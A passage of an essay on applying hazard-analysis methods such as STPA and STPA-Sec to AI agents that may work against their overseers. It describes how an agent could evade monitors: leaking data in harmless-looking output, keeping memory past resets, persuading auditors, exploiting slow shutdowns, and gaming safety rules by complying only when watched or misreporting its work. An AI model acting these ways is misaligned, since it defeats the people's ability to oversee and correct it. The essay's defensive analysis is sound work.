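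Agents can fail together, which weakens a second objection, that designing for adversaries wastes effort on rare cases. A rate of eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions would support that objection only if agents failed more or less independently. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. If each had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about five would have joined. Designs that rely on many good components outvoting a few bad ones fail when most of the components go bad together.

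The objection is a good argument against treating every action as a possible attack. Misreading a request for a web page layout wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, and guarding against sabotage in such cases would take more time than it saved. It would also do nothing about vague instructions, which cause far more of the problems developers report. Guarding against sabotage is worthwhile where an action is hard to reverse or where one failure could spread across many agents.

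The worry that such designs breed harmful distrust is the hardest to dismiss. In the prescribing experiment, correct advice cut errors by more than half, and a prescriber who had learned to suspect the software might have ignored the advice and lost that benefit. Experiments, including some with deliberately hostile AI teammates, can measure how suspicion affects an overseer's judgement. But much of the protection does not require anyone to be suspicious. A restricted token and a delay on deletions work the same way whatever the engineer thinks of the agent. Telling staff instead to watch the agent for signs of treachery gives them a kind of monitoring task that people do badly, and may make it harder for them to work with an agent that is merely faulty.

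## STPA-Sec: adding an attacker to the hazard analysis

A delay on deletions can save a company's data whether the agent deleting it is confused, hijacked or hostile. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, applied much the same reasoning to security as a whole. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends STPA to losses that someone causes on purpose.

Security analysts usually begin with threats, asking who might attack, by what route, and how to block them. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compared seven established methods and classed six of them as threat-oriented. Such methods work well against known attacks but less well on new kinds of system, for which nobody has a good list of threats. Young and Leveson instead begin with the losses, then look for system states that would make those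 losses possible and for constraints that keep the system out of those states. A threat matters because it exploits a vulnerable state that the system's own structure allowed to arise. Removing that state can defeat several threats at once, including some that nobody thought of.

The idea had a precursor in Laracy's MIT thesis, *A systems-theoretic security model for large scale, complex systems*, which Leveson supervised. Laracy objected that risk-based and game-theoretic security models borrow assumptions from reliability theory and economics that do not fit security threats. STPA-Sec needs fewer such assumptions because analysts complete most of the analysis before considering what an attacker would do.

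Young, a US Air Force officer, also produced a modified version for military use. According to the Sustainability Leaders Network biography *William Young*, the Air Force made it the baseline method for its new Mission Defense Teams. This suggests that working teams can use the method, but doesn't show that it stops attacks.

### Where intent enters

Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Inclusive Model Based Systems Engineering Project 1* (2026) describes an analysis of a single command, "Engine STOP", in MARVEL, a small nuclear reactor whose heat drives Stirling engines to make electricity. Operators can run the engines by hand or over a network from a control room. The analysts considered both deliberate and accidental digital threats to the command and found six unsafe control actions, which could damage the engines, trip the reactor, or cool it so abruptly that its components suffer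 thermal shock.

The last of these outcomes is enough to show how the method works. The details below are a simplified illustration and not Sandia's.

The loss is a damaged reactor, and the hazard is that its components cool faster than they can tolerate. STPA-Sec calls this hazard a vulnerability, but the analyst still derives a constraint by inverting it. At the top of the control structure, an operator sends commands over the network to the engines' control units, and temperature readings come back over the same network. One unsafe control action is "the operator does not give Engine STOP when the reactor has stopped producing heat and the engines are still drawing heat from it".

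So far the analysis could be an ordinary STPA. The analyst first considers intent in the fourth step, when writing loss scenarios to explain why the operator did nothing. A temperature sensor may have stuck at its last high reading, so the operator believes the reactor is still hot and leaves the engines running. An intruder on the network could cause the same false belief and the same mistake by replacing the low readings with earlier, higher ones. The analyst also has to consider cases where the operator gives the command but it never arrives, because the network is overloaded or an intruder blocks it.

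### How much the cause matters

The main claim behind STPA-Sec is that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so an analyst can leave intent until late in the analysis. In the reactor, the flaw is that the operator depends on readings that nobody can check. Whether the claim holds depends on how the engineers repair that flaw.

| Repair | Against an accidental fault | Against an intruder on the network |
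| --- | --- | --- |
| A second temperature sensor on the same network | Helps, because two sensors rarely stick at the same time | Fails if the intruder can alter both readings |
| A checksum, a number calculated from each message to reveal corruption | Catches nearly all garbled messages (a 16-bit checksum misses roughly 1 in 65,000) | Fails if the intruder can calculate the right checksum for a false reading |
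| A hard-wired switch that stops the engines when the reactor gets too cool | Works | Works, unless the intruder can reach the switch |

The claim holds for the switch, which removes the dependence on the network, but not for the other two repairs. Those work only because accidental faults are random or independent of one another. If two independent sensors are each stuck for one hour in every thousand, both will be stuck at once for about one hour in a million, but an intruder who can reach both can make them give wrong readings together at any time.

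Howard (2019), in the Southampton doctoral thesis *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, disputes Young's division between accidents, which well-meaning people cause unintentionally, and security losses, which malevolent people cause on purpose. Attacks often need help from well-meaning people too, such as those who reuse a password or switch off an inconvenient security feature. Howard suggests that Young's military background led him to expect more discipline than most workplaces have. If so, many attacks begin with careless lapses that a safety analyst would recognise.

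STPA partly accounts for an attacker's choice of timing because it defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The analyst has therefore already assumed the conditions that an attacker would wait for. But no company can fix every scenario, and Yu et al. point out that methods based on STPA lack a way to rank them. The obvious ranking, by how often the circumstances would arise by chance, puts a scenario that needs two rare coincidences near the bottom, even if an attacker could easily arrange both.

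Attackers can also adapt to a fix. One of Howard's case studies is a smart electricity meter whose owner tampers with it to get a lower bill. Under the proposed requirements, the meter raises an alert if a month's readings are more than 25% below the local average, and the billing system flags readings more than 20% below what it projected for that meter. These rules would catch a meter that broke and reported almost nothing. But a typical customer who knew the limits could under-report by 19% and save $228 a year on a monthly bill of $100. Another requirement is tamper-evident seals, which inspectors check when readings look suspicious. This customer's readings wouldn't, so some inspections would have to be random. An analyst therefore has reason to revisit the scenarios when attackers could have learned about a control, even if the design hasn't changed.

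### Leaks and data flows

Critics of STPA-Sec have focused on how it handles confidentiality. A control structure shows commands and feedback, and someone who secretly reads a message changes neither. Yu et al. explain that, for a car that receives software updates, STPA-Sec leads the analyst to ask whether the car might accept an illegal request or lose a valid response, but not directly whether someone is listening. They report that *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) made a similar criticism and also found too little guidance on how to come up with scenarios involving deliberate action.

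STPA-DFSec, a variant of STPA-Sec, replaces the control structure with a map of data flows, which shows each function, such as "encrypt this message", with its inputs and outputs. The analyst considers what would happen if each function did not run, ran in a harmful way, or took too long. The causes of these failures may lie in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the computing resources it needs, or the links that carry its data.

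Yu et al. applied both STPA-Sec and the data-flow analysis to a system that unlocks a car with a phone. One STPA-Sec scenario, in which someone maliciously modifies the phone's software, corresponded to three in the data-flow analysis: the software skips the encryption but reports success, uses a forged key, or uses a tampered algorithm. These three scenarios are more useful to engineers than the original. The first resembles the case of the AI agent that claimed to have completed steps it had skipped.

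However, the STPA-Sec analysis also found a leak, in which the phone registers successfully but exposes the user's password, so the comparison does not show that STPA-Sec misses leaks. It probably helped that the first step, which both analyses shared, listed leaks of sensitive information as a vulnerability. Analyses may therefore miss confidentiality problems partly because analysts with a safety background don't think to list them. The car key was also a toy example that excluded development errors and random hardware failures, so it provides little evidence about whether one analysis can deal with accidents and attacks together.

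### A separate step for the attacker

*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) notes that when security is part of the causal analysis, it comes after most of the safety work. Howard tried this arrangement on the smart meters and found that the last step became unwieldy, because an analyst can imagine endless attackers, and that it missed attacks that leave every control action working properly. For example, someone could bribe or blackmail an administrator of the billing system into adding malware to every message sent to the meters. The meters can go on measuring and billing correctly, so an analyst who looks only for unsafe commands has no reason to notice the attack.

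The theoretical part of Howard's answer is the Systems-Theoretic Accident & Attack Model and Processes (STAAMP). In the accident model behind STPA, a system drifts towards a boundary of safety as people trade safety for lower cost or convenience. STAAMP adds a boundary of security. A system can cross either boundary or both, and some design choices move it away from both. For example, access controls on a factory machine keep out both intruders and untrained staff. An emergency stop button that anyone can press lets bystanders halt the machine despite these controls.

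In the method built on this model, the analyst considers the attacker in a separate step, after the analysis of unsafe control actions. The analyst marks every point on the control structure where someone could interfere, then describes a few adversaries by their aims, access, knowledge and likely actions, and writes requirements against each. Using only a few adversaries keeps the work manageable, but the result depends heavily on which ones the analyst picks. Howard tested the method only on the meters and a fleet of drones, and left direct comparison with other methods to future work.

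### Effects before causes

The Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors (SAFE) instead makes the attacker less prominent. Procter (2016) developed it from STPA in *A Development and Assurance Process for Medical Application Platform Apps*, for software that coordinates medical devices. The analyst takes one component at a time and works out how bad inputs could make it dangerous, then uses 18 classes of fault to work out what could go wrong inside it. In *SAFE and Secure*, Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017) joined SAFE's categories to an adversary model that security researchers had long used, by describing both faults and attacks by their immediate effect on the component. For example, if a message doesn't arrive, the component has to cope without it, whether a cable broke or an intruder blocked the signal.

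An example program in Procter's dissertation shows what such an analysis has to cover. The program controls a painkiller pump by giving it permission to run for a few minutes at a time, depending on the patient's blood oxygen level. Permission expires by itself, so the pump does not keep running if messages stop. If the program receives an impossible reading, above 100%, it gives no permission. This is a good defence against a sensor that produces nonsense, but an attacker would send a plausible reading, such as 98%, and the program would allow three minutes. The analyst therefore needs to treat believable false values as a different problem from absurd ones, but doesn't need to know who sent them.

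SAFE is meant for small hardware and software components that analysts can examine completely, and Procter leaves people and organisations to ordinary STPA. An agent built on a large language model is software, but nobody can examine it completely. SAFE would be more useful for the components around the agent, such as the program that checks its requests.

### When the suspect is inside the control structure

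The intruder in the reactor example and the customer with the smart meter both tamper with the control structure's signals from outside. Howard defines an adversary as an "unauthorised party" and suggests treating it as a malicious environment. The bribed administrator does not fit this description very well, and neither does an AI agent that a company has installed and allowed to change its code.

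The basic categories of security analysis can include an adversarial AI component. Torkildson (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, describes a framework that separates malicious threats from accidental ones and considers where they originate. A security threat can come from the environment or from within the system. Likewise, Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, wants security to cover more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

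Analysts can apply STPA-Sec to an AI system without assuming it may be adversarial. Harguess (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, used the method on a system that helps people make decisions. The unsafe control actions included AI outputs that bypass validation, feedback that arrives too late, and interfaces that erode operators' trust, all of which can occur even if the AI isn't working against its controls.

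The earlier example of a coding agent that deletes a storage volume holding customers' live data shows what changes if the AI may be adversarial. The agent is a controller, but it also supplies some of the feedback the engineer uses to control it.

In the first step, the losses stay the same but the list of hazards grows. One new hazard is that the company can find out what the agent did only from the agent itself. This hazard can exist for months while all the work goes well. Inverting it gives the constraint that the company must be able to establish what the agent did from evidence the agent does not control.

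At the second step, the analyst has to record where each arrow on the map goes and who can influence it. The agent writes its own report to the engineer, and it may also influence the test results if it can edit the tests. Monitoring records are independent only as long as the agent can't alter them or the system that makes them. The analyst should also look for channels that nobody designed, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face, which would not have appeared on a map of agents working in isolation.

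The third step still uses the four types of unsafe control action, but the analyst has more contexts to check. One unsafe control action for the engineer is "approves a request when the agent's description of it is false". For the agent, the analyst also has to consider sequences of commands, because commands that are harmless separately can do damage together. A hostile agent could look for harmful combinations that an honest one would produce only by accident.

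The fourth step changes most. In the honest version of the deletion, the agent and the engineer are both mistaken about what the volume holds. In the hostile version, the agent knows what it holds and only the engineer is mistaken, so an analyst who looks for a flaw in the agent's process model won't find one.

This difference affects which repairs work. Clearer labels on storage volumes would help an honest agent avoid the mistake, but they would also help a hostile agent find the live data. Authentication, a standard defence against outsiders who forge messages, does little here because the engineer needs to know whether the agent's report is true, and a digital signature can prove only that the agent sent it.

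Howard's requirements for the bribed administrator are a better starting point. A second person must confirm every change an administrator proposes, and a log of all changes is kept at a higher privilege level than the administrators have. Both requirements can be adapted to an agent. The party confirming changes should not be another copy of the same model, which might share the agent's aims, and the agent should have no way to change the log or gain the privileges needed to do so.

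Other controls apply less well to an AI agent. *Cyber Vulnerabilities in ICS* (Khan, 2019), a set of slides on industrial control systems, lists three ways to enforce a security constraint: design, such as interlocks; procedures; and social controls, such as regulation, culture and insurance. Social controls can influence the company that runs an agent and the people who oversee it. We have much less reason to expect them to restrain the agent itself, so design should be the main way to constrain what the agent can do.

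## Hazard analyses of AI agents that may not be trustworthy

Researchers have published at least four hazard analyses of AI systems that might not do what their owners want. Two concern agents that work inside AI companies, one covers a generic system in which people oversee an AI, and the earliest concerns a hypothetical weapon.

### An imagined combat drone

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) analysed an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It used two methods from human factors (also called ergonomics). In both, the analyst draws a diagram of the work and then imagines parts of it failing.

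Work Domain Analysis represents the system's purposes, the values it should respect, its functions and its equipment as nodes. An analyst might break the node "avoid civilian casualties" by supposing that the drone fails to do so, then work out the consequences. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork maps the links along which people, machines and tasks exchange information. The analyst might break the link that carries a commander's order to abort.

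Salmon and colleagues sorted the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (people losing abilities as they come to depend on the machine). They expect existing defence design processes to handle most of the performance risks, but they write that goal alignment and super-intelligence are new to conventional safety management. They want new controls on developers, inside the AI, and in the organisations and rules around it. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) used only broken nodes in an earlier study of the drone, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*. They judged poor performance less critical than the risk of an AI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values or becoming too intelligent for people to manage.

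An AI can sacrifice other values to achieve its goal without being an adversary. Suppose a drone is ordered to destroy a radar quickly, and it flies over a town because that route is shortest. If engineers forbid the route and the drone takes the next shortest one, its goal was badly specified. If it keeps using the old route and reports a false position, it is deceiving the engineers.

A broken link represents information that never arrives, so the analyst has to consider false reports separately. A commander who receives no position report at least knows that something is wrong, but would not know this from a false report.

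These methods can produce very long lists of risks. McLean, King and colleagues applied the broken-links method to an imagined AGI that manages a road transport system and identified 363 risks. The number depends heavily on how many links the analysts draw, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the system would be.

### An agent that might steal its company's code

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started with an agent whose trustworthiness is unknown. The agent does research for an AI company and can run experiments, browse the web, and read and write files in the company's code repository. The setup comes from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch is from AI control, a field whose safeguards are meant to prevent harm even if the AI is trying to deceive its overseers.

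The model of the system has 14 entities. A developer gives the agent tasks. A weaker model, the trusted monitor, checks the agent's work. A second copy of the agent can also check it, and Mylius calls this copy the untrusted monitor because it might collude with the first. Suspicious work can go to a human auditor or to a trusted editor, another copy of the weaker model, which can rewrite the work. Software called the scaffold passes work between them and resets the agent's memory. An automated review screens the agent's requests for files, and a periodic evaluator tests the monitors and the auditor with simulated attacks. A group of developers called the blue team maintains the safeguards and can shut the deployment down.

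The list of entities describes the weaker model as incapable of scheming. If this assumption is wrong, the trusted monitor and the trusted editor could fail together, since they are copies of the same model.

Mylius counts 18 hazards and prints four:

- The agent sends sensitive data outside the company.
- It creates unauthorised communication channels.
- It hides sensitive data in output that looks harmless.
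- It installs backdoors, meaning hidden ways in, in the company's code or systems.

An honest agent could send data out by mistake, but it would be unlikely to hide the data in harmless-looking output. The analysis therefore includes the possibility of a hostile agent from the first step, whereas STPA-Sec introduces intent only at the fourth. This makes the threat hard to overlook. However, all four hazards describe what the agent does, while Leveson and Thomas want hazards to be states of the whole system. An analyst who starts with the agent's harmful actions may pay less attention to what the company does wrong.

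Mylius partly avoids this problem in the loss scenarios, which cover technical, human and organisational causes. Two of the four detailed scenarios concern the memory reset. In one, the reset function has a bug that nobody found in testing, and the scaffold proceeds as if the memory were gone because nothing checks whether it is. In the other, the agent has deliberately kept information somewhere the reset does not reach. In both cases, the agent can plan across many tasks.

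The bug is an ordinary fault that might do no harm with an honest agent, but it becomes dangerous when the agent has something to plan. Checking the agent's memory after each reset would reveal the bug but might miss information stored elsewhere.

### Deception as an entry in a checklist

An analyst has to think of such causes, and one trained on aircraft or chemical plants may miss those peculiar to AI. Barrett and colleagues therefore turned STPA's general list of causes into prompts about AI. They took the simplest control loop, in which people send commands to a system containing an AI and receive feedback from it, and worked out how an AI could make each part fail.

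One prompt about the feedback is that the AI may give the human controller inaccurate information, leaving them with a false belief. Others concern the controller, who may underestimate what the AI can do or depend on it too much to switch it off. A safety engineer can use the prompts to start from a hazard and look for causes, while a regulator can use them to start from a trait such as deception and see which failures it could produce.

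Barrett and colleagues list misaligned goals, deception and awareness of being tested among the causes of failure. They also write that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend. These positions are consistent, because an analyst can list misaligned goals as a cause without knowing how to correct them. But the list treats deception as a trait, alongside inscrutability, and does not prompt the analyst to consider what the agent might try to hide or what information it has about the checks.

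In their worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag plans for a bombing. Human overseers review samples of what the agent did and did not flag, and also hear about threats from other sources. In one scenario, the agent decides that a certain group is harmless, stops flagging its conversations, and manipulates information so that the samples do not show this. The other sources are then especially valuable because their information does not pass through the agent, but they can expose the problem only if they happen to learn of a threat that the agent concealed.

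Another scenario shows that disobedience can be hard to interpret. The overseers tell the agent to flag every chat containing a certain term. The agent realises that this would swamp the human analysts with false alarms, so it does not comply. The overseers notice and force it to obey, which makes a missed bomb threat more likely. To them, the agent's helpful refusal looks much like a hostile one. Letting the agent explain its objection would help if it were honest, but a hostile agent could give the same explanation.

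Barrett and colleagues found their prompts easy to apply, and many of them fitted the example. This is weak evidence, since they wrote both the prompts and the example. A better test would be to give the prompts to some analysts but not others, and compare what the two groups find. The framework also leaves out collusion between agents in different systems, as well as people who deliberately undermine control.

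### Who stops the agent, and when

In Mylius's shutdown scenario, the blue team detects an agent's attempt to send code out of the company but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish high-priority research. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. The blue team also wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough while the agent completes its task, and decision-makers underestimate the damage a leak would do. The agent steals the code, and the company now has a precedent for overriding its shutdown protocol. Although the agent is hostile, the failures that follow the detection are all familiar organisational ones.

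Carlucci and colleagues looked for who would hold such authority in a real company. They used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding gaps in a description of how a system is supposed to operate. AI developers do not publish such a description, so the researchers assembled one for a generic company from safety frameworks, reports on models, and legislation. Four control actions had no named controller:

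- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and summarising them every quarter, as California law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have people who do all this, but they found that outsiders cannot tell. They found a similar gap one level up. The public documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxes (restricted environments for running the agent), but not who writes the policies that these measures enforce.

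They also report that someone has the authority to expand a model's deployment but nobody has the authority to contract it. This seems slightly overstated, because the executive who can approve temporary deployment before a full audit also makes decisions that, according to their own table, may restrict the scope of deployment. But nobody is named as the person who would withdraw a model already in use when it starts to look unsafe, which is the decision the blue team put off.

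A stop command can come too late even when it is clear who has the authority to give it. Carlucci and colleagues attribute this partly to delayed feedback and partly to slow procedures. These problems need different fixes. Suppose an agent writes a harmful change that goes live after 20 minutes. The safety team learns of the change 30 minutes after it was written and needs another 15 minutes to get approval to stop the agent. Removing the approval step would still leave the team 10 minutes late, so the company would have to detect the change sooner or delay its release longer.

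Average response times are misleading when an agent is strategic. If reviewers respond within half an hour on weekdays and within ten hours at weekends, the average over the week is about 3.2 hours. That average is reasonable for accidents that are equally likely on any day. But an agent that knew the schedule could wait for the weekend, so the company should plan for ten hours.

Barrett and colleagues add that people may also delay because they are unwilling to take an AI offline, even when they know they should. Critical services may depend on it, or managers may have staked their reputations on it. Faster alerts would not help much in that case, but a rule that stops the agent automatically might, provided the same managers cannot suspend it.

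### The person who checks the work

The human auditor is supposed to catch what the monitors miss. In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent persuades the auditor to classify malicious work as trustworthy. The designers assumed that the auditor would resist manipulation and that the agent would not attempt it. They let the agent's persuasive text reach the auditor. They also did not rotate auditors, which gave the agent a chance to build a relationship with one of them, and nobody checked the auditor's decisions.

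An agent that remembered earlier audits could better tailor its arguments to a particular person, so a failed memory reset makes this scenario more likely. Mylius presents the two separately, and an analyst who considered them one at a time could miss the connection.

A reviewer can also be misled without any attempt at persuasion. In what Carlucci and colleagues call "rationale-anchored review", a coding agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming that the code fits the stated intention instead of judging it independently. More time would not solve this, because even a careful reviewer has the agent's account in mind.

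Some fixes address only one of these problems. Rotating auditors makes it harder for an agent to cultivate one of them, but a new auditor who reads the same explanation is just as likely to be anchored by it, and so is a second reviewer. If reviewers write down what the code appears to do before they see the explanation, they should be less anchored by it, and a hostile agent would have less chance to frame the decision.

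Carlucci and colleagues inferred the anchoring from how the work is organised and did not measure it. A company could measure it by planting known defects in code and comparing how many of the defects reviewers find with and without the agent's explanation.

### Safeguards that weaken over time

Rationale-anchored review is one of four patterns that Carlucci and colleagues found with FRAM, the method for studying how ordinary variation in work combines. Their model has six functions, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. The other three patterns show how good safeguards can become inadequate even if none of them fails.

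Correlated control drift happens when the same pressures loosen several controls at once. For example, staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the amount of code to review grows and the review requirements stay the same. Each change may be sensible on its own, but the effects multiply. If three independent checks each miss 10% of problems, 1 problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check comes to miss 30%, 27 in 1,000 do, and more will if the checks also begin to miss the same problems.

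A similar mismatch arises suddenly when the company installs a more capable model but the monitors are still calibrated to the old one.

Codebase saturation happens more slowly, as the agent's output becomes part of the code it reads as context for each new task. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent consistently overlooks a certain kind of flaw, the tests that should catch it will miss it too.

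None of this requires ill intent, but some of the evidence would mean something different if the agent were strategic. A monitoring rule that has never caught anything may be useless, or it may be deterring the agent. Removing the rule is reasonable if the agent would behave the same way without it. Otherwise, the company may remove a control because it was effective. Barrett and colleagues describe the same error among regulators, who may relax rules after a period without accidents.

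### How much of an adversary the analyses contain

Most of the findings need no hostile AI, even in the studies that allow for one.

| Analysis | Where an AI with its own aims comes in | A failure that needs no ill intent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salmon and colleagues | Mainly in the goal alignment and super-intelligence categories | The drone performs its task badly |
| Mylius | In the hazards, and in scenarios such as the persuaded auditor | A bug leaves the agent's memory intact |
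| Barrett and colleagues | In prompts about goals and deception | Overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate |
| Carlucci and colleagues | In a few of the 35 loss patterns | An approval procedure delays the stop command |

By a rough count, five of the 35 loss patterns that Carlucci and colleagues list would suit a hostile agent. They are false feedback, a shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation, processes that continue after the agent stops, working around a restriction, and evasive action just before a shutdown. Only the evasive action is hard to explain as an accident. For example, an honest agent trying to finish its task may work around a restriction, and a frozen program cannot cooperate with its own shutdown.

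Carlucci and colleagues' choice of methods also limited what they could find. They decided against the hazard and operability study, in which analysts look for departures from a plant's intended operation, partly because it assumes a clear design intent "rather than adversarial dynamics". They used FRAM, which assumes that everyone is doing their best, so their four patterns should not be read as a list of what a hostile agent might do.

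To model a strategic agent, an analyst would have to specify what goals it might have, what information it has about the controls, and how it might respond to each repair. None of the four studies does this systematically. Mylius comes closest, and recommends that companies repeat the analysis after making repairs. With a strategic agent, the repeated analysis would have to cover the agent's response as well as the repairs. For instance, if the company starts rotating auditors, the agent may stop trying to persuade one person and look for arguments that persuade most people.

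An analyst might stop short of this because nobody knows what a hostile agent would want, so the analysis would be guesswork, and because a detailed account could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept their scenarios too abstract to serve as a blueprint. A company that fixed only the failures that can happen without ill intent would still be much safer, but it would probably leave problems such as the persuaded auditor until last.

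### What other analysts might have found

Carlucci and colleagues note that analysts must use judgement to draw the system's boundary, choose the losses and decide what counts as a controller. They describe variation in these judgements as normal for qualitative methods, which make the judgements visible for others to check.

The analyses by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues both concern an agent writing code inside an AI company, so comparing them gives some idea of how much such analyses can vary. Each lists six losses, four of which are nearly the same: intellectual property, reputation, money and legal trouble. Mylius adds lost research productivity and lost operational capacity. Carlucci and colleagues add breaches of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, and the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure.

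These choices affect the later findings. Mylius concentrates on stolen code, and the worked scenarios do not include the agent's judgement gradually spreading through a company's tests. Carlucci and colleagues treat safety oversight as a single controller in their STPA, and none of their loss patterns involves the agent winning over a particular auditor. A company that used only one of these analyses would miss an important hazard.

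Two teams could estimate how many loss scenarios they had both missed by analysing the same system separately. If one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, there are about 60 in total, of which the teams have found 50 and missed about ten. This estimate of ten is probably too low, because both teams tend to miss scenarios that are hard to think of, and those that depend on an unfamiliar kind of adversary may be especially hard.

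The estimate also requires the teams to work independently, and the teams behind the existing studies did not. Fillingham co-wrote both Barrett and colleagues' paper and Carlucci and colleagues' paper, and both teams thank Mylius for advice. The studies' agreement that shutdowns may come too late is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Using language models in hazard analysis could introduce a more troubling dependence. Mylius argues that STPA's small, well-defined steps make it easier to delegate parts of the work to language models. Carlucci and colleagues, who used them to draft loss scenarios, warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. One hazard they identify is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria for judging it. An agent that helped write its own hazard analysis would create that hazard, and a hostile agent could leave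 out the scenarios it planned to use.

There is little evidence that these analyses prevent harm. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, but compares it with a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The most practical evidence comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have led to fixes preventing at least four major incidents. The pilot shows that STPA can be worth the effort for improving reliability, but it did not test the method on an AI that might be hostile.

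None of the four studies used data from inside a working system. The drone and the chat monitor are hypothetical, and Mylius worked from a sketch. Carlucci and colleagues found more in public documents than they had expected. One developer reported that people review roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week, and another reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months. These figures indicate the reviewers' workload, but not how many problems they miss.

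For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings by likelihood or severity. They want companies to track the share of agent activity that monitoring covers, the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker. The figures would show whether controls are drifting. They would reveal less about a successful deception, since the time from alert to intervention covers only cases that raised an alert.

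## Writing safety constraints for a component that may game them

A hazard analysis improves safety only once someone turns its findings into safety constraints and enforces them. Inverting a hazard usually gives a good enough constraint for a component that fails by accident. But a strategic component can respond to the constraint itself, so the exact wording matters more, as does who or what checks compliance.

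A safety constraint on an AI that may game it has to describe a state of the world, not the AI's conduct or reports. A part of the system that the AI cannot alter has to enforce the constraint. The constraint also has to specify a source of evidence that the AI does not control, and what happens when that evidence is missing.

### Four ways a constraint can fail

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that checks an agent's actions against formal rules. One of the rules is that after writing a file, the agent must read it back to confirm the result. This is a sensible rule for a careless agent, but a strategic one could defeat it in four ways:

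- It reads the file back and ignores any errors, which meets only the letter of the rule.
- It reads files back only when it expects someone to be watching.
- It reports that it read the file back when it did not.
- It gets the file exempted. Suppose the company requires the check only for high-risk files, and estimates the risk from the agent's own description. The agent can describe the file as unimportant.

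The first failure is a simple case of what AI researchers call specification gaming. In the last, the agent games the measurement that determines whether the rule applies. Each failure requires a different change.

| Failure | Change in wording | Change in enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met in letter only | Require the outcome: the stored file must match the version that a person approved | The storage service compares the two versions |
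| Met only when watched | Cover every file, not a sample | The service makes the comparison before any file goes live |
| Reported as met when it is not | Name the service's record as the evidence | The agent has no way to write to that record |
| Tied to a measurement the AI can lower | Base the risk level on something the agent does not supply | The service sets the level according to where the file will be used |

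The original rule is also weak because it tells the agent to do something. A program that intercepts an agent's actions can block a forbidden one, but it cannot make the agent carry out a required one. He et al. found this limit in one of the systems they compared with theirs. That system could stop a write that lacked an earlier read, but could not ensure that the agent read the file back afterwards. A designer can get around this by making the requirement a condition for something the agent needs, as in "the file does not go live until the service has compared it".

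Similarly, the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues describe must immediately send one email to every attendee whenever it changes an event. The agent could satisfy this rule with blank emails. Under a better rule, the change would take effect only after the calendar service has sent every attendee the new time.

Naming an enforcer in a constraint only requires specifying that the check happens outside the agent's control. The engineers can still decide whether a storage service, a separate program or a person makes the check, so this is consistent with Leveson and Thomas's warning against writing a particular solution into a constraint too early.

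### Keeping sensitive data inside the company

Mylius inverted a hazard to get the constraint "The LLM agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities". This names one actor and one action, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that installs a backdoor through which someone else later takes the data. Mylius lists backdoors, unauthorised channels and hidden data as separate hazards, and each would produce its own constraint, but a list of forbidden acts covers only those the analyst thought of.

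The constraint can be rewritten in six steps:

1. **Constrain the world.** "Sensitive data must not leave the company's systems unless an authorised person releases it." This applies whether the agent sends the data, an intruder takes it, or an employee pastes the agent's output into a public web page.
2. **Define "sensitive" by origin.** A filter that looks for secret code in outgoing messages may miss code in disguise. Doshi and colleagues treat information derived from private data as at least as private as its source. So once an agent has read the secret code, everything it writes counts as sensitive, whatever it looks like.
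3. **Move the enforcement.** All outgoing data passes through a gateway that the agent can neither alter nor bypass.
4. **Name the evidence.** The company relies on the gateway's records, and compares them with the network provider's figures for the amount of data sent. The agent's own account does not count.
5. **Plan for missing evidence.** If data arrives without a label, the gateway treats it as sensitive. If the gateway cannot keep records, it closes.
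6. **Add a fallback.** If data gets out anyway, the company must detect the leak, cut off the agent's access and replace any exposed passwords.

Leaving out the fallback, the result is:

> Sensitive data, and anything written by an agent that has read it, must not leave the company's systems unless an authorised person releases it. A gateway that no agent can alter or bypass must check and record every outgoing transfer. The gateway must block any transfer it cannot record and must treat unlabelled data as sensitive.

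This rule is strict because an agent that has read the code can no longer write freely to anyone outside. Doshi and colleagues suggest softening such rules by, for example, hiding unrelated data from the agent before it writes an email or limiting it to pre-approved templates.

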